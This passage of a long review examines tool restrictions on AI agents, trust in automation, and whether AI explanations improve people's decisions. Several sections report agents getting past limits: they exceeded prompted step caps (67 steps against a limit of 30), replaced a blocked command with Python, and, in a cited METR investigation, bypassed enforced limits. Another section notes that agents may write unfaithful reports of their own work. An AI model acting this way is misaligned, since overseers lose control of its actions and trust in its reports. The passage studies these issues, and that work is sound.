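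HEPTAPOD tested its tools on a simulation of the leptoquark, a hypothetical particle. An agent running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had to simulate the particle at three masses and then recover those masses from the simulated collisions. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the tools. It failed in all ten attempts without them, when it had only a command line, file access, Python and working recipes for launching the physics programs. With so few runs, the true success rate with the tools could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

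Much of the gain came from simpler requests. Without the tools, the agent had to pack whole scripts into its requests, and in nine of ten runs it wrote at least one that the software couldn't parse. When the physics programs ran, the agent reconstructed the masses incorrectly. With the tools, it completed the simulation every time, but three runs failed the final check, which required a plot and peaks close to all three masses. The prompt had not specified exactly which mass to plot.

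The team also estimated the effect of repeated attempts. They put the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds at more than 99%, but the chance that all three succeed at only 29%. A physicist who can recognise the right answer can try again after a failure, but someone who can't, and who needs three such analyses, will probably get at least one wrong result.

Fixed tools can also keep the steps of a calculation consistent. Physicists use several incompatible conventions for signs and units of normalisation, and algebra software can't detect when two steps follow different ones. In *Agentic Diagrammatica* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), the agent therefore fills in a short description of the particles and their interaction, and trusted software does the algebra with one set of conventions. A physicist can then review a few fields instead of pages of code.

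They describe the benefit in terms of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's next action is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a. An agent that is equally likely to use any of four conventions has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always uses the same convention has an entropy of 0. The researchers divide the total entropy roughly into uncertainty about the task, errors caused by long instructions, and variation in how the agent carries out the work. More documentation reduces the first but makes the instructions longer. A fixed tool removes most of the variation in execution without adding documentation.

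Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a designer's mistake in a fixed tool affects every user. The agent can also do only what its designer foresaw, as Menzo and colleagues acknowledge. Their alternative is to give the model the relevant reference material when it has to choose a convention. This leaves the agent unrestricted, but it makes errors less likely without ruling them out. They demonstrated the tools in one session for each of two tasks and didn't compare them with an unrestricted agent, so the number of errors the tools prevented is unknown.

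### Limits in software and limits in prompts

Designers can also limit how many steps an agent takes, which commands it runs and which files it changes. They can state these limits in a prompt or enforce them in software. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in the translation of a large physics program from Fortran to C++.

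The researchers' own system, CodeScribe, checked every action before running it, permitted only listed commands and capped the number of steps. A matching version in Claude Code stated these rules in its prompt. In both, one agent translated files and another reviewed them. No CodeScribe agent exceeded its step limit, but the Claude Code agents often did, and one took 67 steps when its limit was 30.

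The effect on cost depended on the model. With Anthropic's Opus 5, three CodeScribe runs translated 41 files at about $1.02 each, while two Claude Code runs translated 28 files at about $1.51 each. With the cheaper Sonnet 5, CodeScribe was more expensive, at about $2.02 per file over two runs, compared with $1.12 in the single Claude Code run. Sonnet 5's commands often failed in CodeScribe, partly because of the restrictions, and retries used much of its budget.

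Besides enforcement, the systems differed in how they managed the model's context, and one Claude Code run used notes from an earlier session to skip a difficult folder. The overruns are therefore stronger evidence for enforcement than the costs are. Limits set only in the prompt can also work well for a simple ban. Yang and colleagues could only ask Codex not to use its editing tool. In the runs they audited, Codex used the tool 7 and 4 times in the two conditions with this ban, and 344 times in the condition without it.

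Even when enforced, a list of permitted commands rules out very little if it includes a general-purpose programming language. When CodeScribe blocked one agent's command for filtering text, the agent did the same job in Python, which was on the list.

### A valid request can still answer the wrong question

In the flight example, a request to average delays by carrier and count cancellations as zero delay would satisfy every rule in the schema but give the wrong ranking. Menzo and colleagues make the same distinction in physics, where a schema can establish that a request is well formed but not that it makes scientific sense.

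Some systems also check the values, and reject a negative mass or a reaction that doesn't conserve electric charge. A flight tool could reject an average delay of 900 hours. But 16 minutes is a believable delay, so this check would not have helped the office manager.

Menzo and colleagues propose adding a machine-readable *contract* to each operation. A contract would specify a mass in a particular unit, for example, where a schema might require only a number. Software could then compare one step's output with the input the next step needs, and report whether they match, need converting or conflict, or whether this is unclear. For the flights, a contract could require delays for completed flights only, but someone would still have to record that this file lists cancelled flights as 0. Particle physicists don't yet have a shared system of this kind for their agents.

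Passing tests doesn't show that a translation is correct, either. One Fortran file in the CodeScribe experiment defined names for four levels of numerical precision. These should have become number types in C++, and two of the three CodeScribe runs with Opus 5 translated them that way. The third run and all three runs using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote plain integers. Every version passed the tests because none of the translated code used the definitions. The written specification didn't cover this case. The first Claude Code run handled it best, by flagging the file for a person to review.

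### Do understandable models have to be less accurate?

A user may be able to check how a tool built a predictive model and still not understand the model. For the Parkinson's data, DDAP proposed a random forest, gradient boosting, two kinds of neural network and a combination of models. All of these are too complex for a doctor to follow from a patient's data to a prediction. A designer could restrict the tool to simpler models, but the traditional objection is that they would be less accurate.

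The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected that objection in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns. In one example, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts. She also argued that an understandable model helps analysts find problems in their data, which can make the final model more accurate.

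More recent comparisons support Rudin's view only in part. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The interpretable models add up a separate curve for each column, so a reader can see how age, for instance, changes the prediction. But *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that TabPFN, a large and opaque neural network, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The accuracy lost by using an understandable model therefore varies with the data. A tool could fit both kinds of model and tell the user how much less accurate the simpler one is.

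### Do stronger models still need restrictions?

Restrictions can help a weak model do work it would otherwise fail at, but this benefit seems to shrink as models improve. In 2024, a coding agent scored 10.7 percentage points higher on a software repair benchmark with specially designed tools than with a plain command line. Yang and colleagues recount that a later agent, with about 100 lines of code and only a command line, solved more than 74% of a vetted subset of the same benchmark. Part of HEPTAPOD's advantage came from malformed requests, which stronger models write less often. As models improve, blocked operations may also become a larger share of the failures, as they did for Talk2Data.

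Stronger models may also be better at getting around restrictions. Dhruv and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that groups of agents had bypassed well-enforced limits to finish their assigned work.

Menzo and colleagues expect the main value of fixed operations to shift from enabling the work to making it easier to audit. Even if a capable model can write the whole calculation itself, a record of named operations, inputs and software versions is easier to review than a new program. They would turn the settled parts of the work into tools and leave methods that are still changing to free-form code.

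This is a good argument for restricting routine analysis even when the model could manage without restrictions. How much this helps a non-specialist depends on how the inputs are worded. The office manager could question "cancelled flights: count as 0 minutes late", but probably not `fill_value=0`. The experiments with HEPTAPOD, TempoQL and CodeScribe measured what the models got right, but didn't test whether people catch more mistakes when reviewing a short list of inputs than when reviewing code.

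## What has human-factors research found about trust in automation?

Whether people catch a mistake depends partly on whether they look for one. Researchers in *human factors*, the study of how people work with machines, examined this long before language models existed. They studied pilots, ships' officers and plant operators who supervised automatic equipment, and students who did simplified versions of those jobs. Later research on trust in AI takes much of its vocabulary from this work.

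### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1995, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used *misuse* to mean relying on automation when it can't do the job, and *disuse* to mean rejecting automation that can. Misuse is close to overreliance. They also used *abuse* to mean automating a task without regard to how well people can do what remains, which puts some of the responsibility on designers and managers.

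Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain misuse and disuse largely through trust, which guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand fully. They describe three bases for trust. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it works. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and for what uses. The office manager with the flight data might trust a tool because its earlier answers were right, because its method looks sensible, or because its maker designed it for airline reports. Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile. People who are new to a system have no record of its performance and often start from its purpose, but purpose is little help with a general AI tool that its maker offers for almost everything.

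*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and *specificity*, which is whether trust follows the capability of a particular function, or of the system at a particular moment. For example, an AI tool that writes Python may add numbers correctly every time but often select the wrong rows. Someone with a single level of trust for the whole tool would trust its arithmetic too little and its row selection too much.

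This theory weakens the argument for showing people a tool's code to increase their trust in it. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also recommend showing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand, much as Sivaraman and colleagues proposed for AI tools 22 years later. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if its users can tell when to rely on it.

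Trust also depends on things that have little to do with capability. In studies that Lee and See review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly. A polished dashboard might have a similar effect on a manager.

### How trust changes with experience

People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they see little that could change their minds. People who trust it highly check it less often, and their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to automate everything and another to do everything by hand.

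John Lee and Neville Moray measured this process with operators who ran a simulated plant. They found that trust had inertia. It fell after a fault and recovered gradually, roughly as a first-order differential equation predicts. In the simplest version, if a single fault lowers trust by D, the loss that remains after time t is

L(t) = D e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ sets how fast trust recovers. If τ were ten tasks, about 37% of the lost trust would still be missing after ten tasks and about 14% after twenty. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

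The equation assumes that the operator notices the fault. A plant operator can usually see that a pump is delivering too little, but the office manager can't notice a silent error. D is then zero, and the wrong answer counts as another success. With enough silent errors, a user's trust could rise while the tool got worse.

Lee and See also report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large, constant error. People will keep using automation with a fault they know about, because they can allow for it. A manager who knew that a tool always counted cancelled flights as on time could work around the problem.

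Self-confidence also affects how much people trust and rely on automation. In one experiment with a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A non-specialist who asks an AI tool for a regression is like a driver in an unfamiliar city, and may keep relying on the tool after seeing it fail. The same person may be much harder to mislead about the subject of the data, such as which clinics have long waits.

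### Complacency and automation bias

People detected almost all of an automatic system's failures when monitoring it was their only task. They missed far more when they also had other tasks and the system was highly reliable. Inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults might have explained this result, so Parasuraman and colleagues repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and found the same pattern.

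Researchers call this lapse in monitoring *complacency*. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked it to *automation bias*, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own search for information. Automation bias leads to *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and *errors of commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice, sometimes despite evidence against it.

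The office manager would make an error of omission by assuming that the flight data had no problems because the tool mentioned none. The manager would make an error of commission by choosing Carrier A on the tool's advice despite colleagues' complaints about its cancellations.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Both conclusions are discouraging for designers who hope to solve the problem by telling users to check the output. People who use AI agents also normally have other tasks competing for their attention, since many delegate work so that they can do something else.

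The form of a signal may make some difference. Lee and See distinguish automation that indicates when all is well from automation that warns of a problem, and cite evidence that people treat warnings more cautiously. A tidy table resembles an all-clear signal, even if the designer didn't intend one, while a note that the average counts two cancelled flights as 0 minutes late is closer to a warning.

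Occasional manual work can also help people notice when automation fails. In a flight simulation, participants who took over monitoring engine status for ten minutes became substantially better at detecting later failures. A non-specialist usually can't take over a statistical analysis, but the office manager could work out one carrier's average by hand and would probably notice the cancelled flights.

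Not checking may still be a reasonable choice. Moray argued that an operator can be right to monitor a system only occasionally, given the time and effort checking takes and the chance of a failure. If one answer in 200 is wrong and a ten-minute check always reveals the error, a user who checks everything will find one error for every 33 hours of checking. That is too much work for a rough travel budget, but not for a drug dose.

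Asking people about their attitudes is a poor way to find out who will check an automated system for errors. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people who are more trusting may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

### Telling people why an aid might err

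An obvious remedy is to explain a system's weaknesses to its users. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also classified each slide.

The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

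One plausible reason is that the explanation made errors less alarming but no easier to spot, which can help or harm. Suppose a user receives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions. Before the explanation, the user accepts 80% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Afterwards, the user accepts all the correct advice and 90% of the wrong advice.

| | Correct decisions if the aid is right 90 times | Correct decisions if the aid is right 50 times |
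|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 77 | 65 |
| After the explanation | 91 | 55 |

The user accepts more wrong advice in both cases. With a good aid, the user also accepts enough extra correct advice to outweigh the added errors. An experiment that used only a good aid would therefore show a benefit, even though the user had become worse at rejecting mistakes.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. They told participants in advance which features of the situation an imperfect aid used to make its recommendations. Participants followed the aid more often and performed better. Since more compliance improved the results, the aid's advice must generally have been better than their own judgement. With a worse aid, the same instructions might have lowered performance.

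More recent work offers some evidence that transparency can help people tell good advice from bad. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants chose which of several uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. They used the advice more accurately when transparency was greater. But the researchers note that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the advice, so an experiment has to measure accuracy and agreement separately.

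Tatasciore and colleagues found that displaying the automation's confidence in its advice did not improve how accurately people used that advice, and Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates in a second experiment. Adding "90% confident" to an AI tool's answer may therefore do little to help the person reading it, even if the number is right.

A general warning in the flight analysis that "the tool may misread how files record missing values" would resemble the explanation in the Fort Sill studies. It would give the manager a reason to forgive a mistake without helping the manager find one, as the line about the two cancelled flights does.

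### Three levels of transparency

Much of the research on what a system should show its operator uses the *situation awareness-based agent transparency* model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014 for soldiers working with autonomous machines. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the model has one level for each of these three parts.

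| Level | What the agent shows | Example from a robot that accompanies a squad | Possible equivalent in the flight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing | Its current resources | "Averaging the delays for each carrier" |
| 2 | Why | Its priorities as it follows the squad | "Counting cancelled flights as 0 because the file lists them that way" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | The effect on its future resources | "Leaving them out would reverse the ranking" |

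The robot's display also showed how uncertain this information was. Level 3 is the hardest to apply to data analysis, because once an average has been calculated, there is no future outcome to predict. The nearest equivalent may be to show how a different choice in the analysis would change the result.

Engineers sometimes use "transparent" in the opposite sense, for automation that works so smoothly that the operator doesn't notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call this "seeing-through" transparency, as opposed to "seeing-into". They examine MCAS, the flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Emails between the system's developers and the regulator indicate that they deliberately made MCAS invisible to pilots. A data tool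 that fills in missing values without telling the user takes the same approach, though the stakes are lower.

### What operators gained from seeing more

In the broadest review of these experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Just over half were military. Transparency generally seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The reviewers didn't extend this conclusion to people who only monitored an agent, and results varied with the task and with how designers built the information into the display.

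In a related experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional nautical navigators interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but not on workload.

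Skraaning and colleagues are more sceptical, at least about the three-level model. In the tests they reviewed, performance sometimes improved as predicted but sometimes didn't follow the levels. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and one experiment found no effect on situation awareness. Designers had also put different information at the same level, so a test might have failed because of a poor display or a poor model. The model's developers had earlier reviewed three of their own research programmes in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. They concluded that the model was still useful and proposed extending it so that information also flows from the human to the agent.

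The finding most directly relevant to AI agents comes from research on process control. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits when they made the automation of individual components visible, but not in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure itself. They advise caution about applying the principle to agents. An AI tool that chooses the rows, writes the code and reports the answer is more like the automated procedure than an automatic valve.

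It is also hard to know which part of a display is helping. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of a system's recommendations from those of the additional information it provided. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate. More information made them faster, lowered their workload and increased their trust, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had expected information to help most when people had to decide without a recommendation. Users may therefore like a more detailed display and feel it makes the work easier even when it doesn't improve their decisions.

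Research on whether people rely appropriately on AI advice has had mixed results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The experiments tested various interventions, including explanations of AI predictions. Of the effects they classified, seven were positive, five were negative and six showed no explicit effect. Raees and Papangelis also warn that a rise in trust doesn't show that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

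### What carries over to a lay user

The findings on attention probably apply best to non-specialists. Experts became complacent even though they knew their equipment and could recognise a failure, so people without that knowledge or skill are likely to as well. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, so recent evidence doesn't come entirely from pilots and engineers.

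Even a novice in an experiment has a narrow task and clear instructions. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), for example, 73 undergraduates each completed 150 missions in which they chose between two vehicles, so they had many chances to learn what the display meant. An office manager using an AI tool may ask about flight delays once and about something entirely different the next day.

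Professional operators also work with systems that do the same few things repeatedly. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), writing about railway signalling, discuss definitions of trust that begin with an accurate mental model, which lets an operator understand and predict the system. Such a model is much harder to form for a tool that writes a new program for each request. A constrained tool has a fixed set of operations, so people can learn what it does well and badly.

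The theory also assumes that someone designed the display. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that a language-model agent writes its own account of its work, and that this account may not be faithful.

The lack of feedback may be the most serious difference. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told participants how accurate a decision aid was and gave them training and feedback that let them judge their own skill. Participants then ignored the aid on easier tasks and relied on it on harder ones. The office manager doesn't know how accurate the tool is or how accurate their own judgment is, and may never learn that the ranking of the two carriers was wrong.

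Users can get some feedback by asking the tool questions whose answers they already know. The manager could count one carrier's completed flights by hand and compare the total with the tool's. If the tool answered ten for Carrier A instead of eight, the manager would discover that it was counting cancelled flights. Testing only Carrier B, which cancelled nothing, would give the manager false confidence because the tool's answer would be correct.

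## Do explanations improve people's decisions or only their confidence?

Unlike the office manager, researchers running an experiment choose the questions and know the answers, so they can count how often an explanation leads people to accept right answers and how often it leads them to accept wrong ones.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

In a hypothetical example, a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Some users see only the answers, and others also see an explanation for each.

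| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 17 (85%) |
| All answers accepted | 82 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 79 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 27.5 points | 10 points |

The correct decisions include cases where users rejected a wrong answer, because rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves the right answer, "no".

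Acceptance rises from 82 answers to 93, but accuracy rises only from 78% to 79%. A company that tracked only acceptance would see a clear success. Both groups would have done better by accepting every answer, which would have given them 80 correct answers.

Users become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrinks from 27.5 percentage points to 10. The accuracy figure does not reflect this loss, just as it did not in the example that followed the Fort Sill studies.

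The explanations prevent six rejections of right answers but cause five acceptances of wrong ones, so they do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. An office manager who rejects a correct average loses a few minutes, while one who accepts a wrong average may sign a contract with the wrong airline. The example also overstates the benefit of rejecting a wrong average, because the manager still doesn't have the right one.

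Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 measured overreliance, and only eight measured the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Most of the experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which allows two further measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since the agreement may be a coincidence. These measures work better for a doctor who can make a diagnosis unaided than for a manager who has no idea what a regression will show.

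### Explainability and trust

Much of the research measures trust instead of decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of systems that don't generate text, and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. A correlation of that size means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

Even that average may not describe any particular tool well. The studies' results varied widely, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37.

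Atf and Lewis searched for computing papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", so they could easily have missed an experiment on "interpretability" and "reliance". They kept 90 of 1,305 search results and excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics. Yet they report that 30 of the 90 measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, and they don't explain how they got correlations from those. A correlation also can't show whether explanations made people trust a system or people who already trusted it found it easier to understand.

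More trust would not necessarily be an improvement. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

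A display can also raise trust without helping people do anything better. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. About half saw a chart that used the model's internal activity to predict the chatbot's personality, including how sycophantic or toxic it would be. Those who saw it later rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group, and called the chart very helpful. But they revised their instructions no more often than the other group, produced similar chatbots and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour. The effect on trust is uncertain, though, because the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups.

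### Experiments before chatbots

Earlier experiments tested explanations of models that predicted a number or a category. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argued in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that researchers can't vary or measure interpretability directly. So they varied two things that might affect it, how many inputs a model used and whether people could see how it worked. They measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its advice and whether they caught its mistakes.

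In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. People who could see the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, which counts against the idea that a simple, visible model makes errors obvious. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

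In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either could alone. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, because if the AI is much more accurate, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise accuracy. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Working with the AI improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

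*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better than people alone. On average, though, they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI supplied explanations made no significant difference. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination also tended to do well where people were better than the AI and badly where the AI was better.

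The results behind these averages vary widely, and few of the experiments involved anything like a modern chatbot, which can write a fluent explanation of almost any answer.

### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Seeing a chatbot's reasoning could help a user notice that the model has overlooked something. Chen, Gao and Liang tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 2025).

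Each participant judged 40 candidates, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation. For the first 20, both the participant and the AI had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than education or experience in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked this rating. They designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the extra rating and less accurate than people with it.

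With the extra rating, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a short version of the reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning shown, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the displayed reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. This is probably part of the explanation, but the reasoning had also made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when the AI was the better judge, so some of their smaller improvement may come from a higher starting point. The task was also artificial, with a formula in place of a real employer's judgement.

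People analyzing data often know things that their tool doesn't. The office manager may know that an airline changed its schedule in March or that one clerk recorded delays in hours, and the tool may have no way of finding out. The experiment suggests that a convincing explanation of the analysis could make the manager less likely to act on that knowledge, even after a warning that the tool doesn't have it.

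### Puzzles and legal reasoning

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They had 27 master's students work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

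| | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, and the explanation raised only their confidence. The experiment had only 27 students and could have missed a small benefit from the explanation, but a second one with 100 students had a similar result. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups that had it. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's estimated probability for each option made no significant difference.

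The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty students answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. Those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, better than the AI itself.

These students accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% in the group without explanations. They also replaced 47.5% of its wrong answers with the right one, compared with 27.5%, so they weren't just agreeing with it more often. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, and accuracy with them was 55.5%. An explanation can therefore improve decisions a lot, though even the most successful group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

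### Explanations, sources and opposing arguments

Three other experiments separate the effect on right answers from the effect on wrong ones. In all three, the AI was right half the time.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw responses from a fictitious AI called Theta before answering. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

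In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people with a high-school education an LLM's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had some background in the subjects but usually couldn't solve the problems. They saw the answer alone or with the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

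In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check public claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

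| Task | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
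| | Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| | Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Fact-checking | Documents | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| | Documents and explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| | Documents and explanation of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

On the factual questions, explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People initially accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers seem more plausible.

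Explanations of wrong answers also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, while their accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question dropped from 65.3% to 27.6%. This could be especially harmful in a data-analysis tool, where a follow-up question is one of the few ways a lay user might uncover a mistake.

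Whether a designer should include explanations may depend on how often the tool is right. If people reacted the same way to a tool with a different error rate, adding explanations to sources would produce more correct decisions when the tool was right more than about 57% of the time, and fewer below that. With a tool that was right 80% of the time, people would decide correctly about 65% of the time with sources alone and 69% with sources and explanations. Both are well below the 80% they would get by accepting everything the tool said.

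The exam results only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. Full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, and tied with the two-sided arguments for the highest accuracy (60.4%). The one-sided argument fits their conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0%.

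Only two-sided arguments clearly improved both figures by several points, but each group had just 25 people. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

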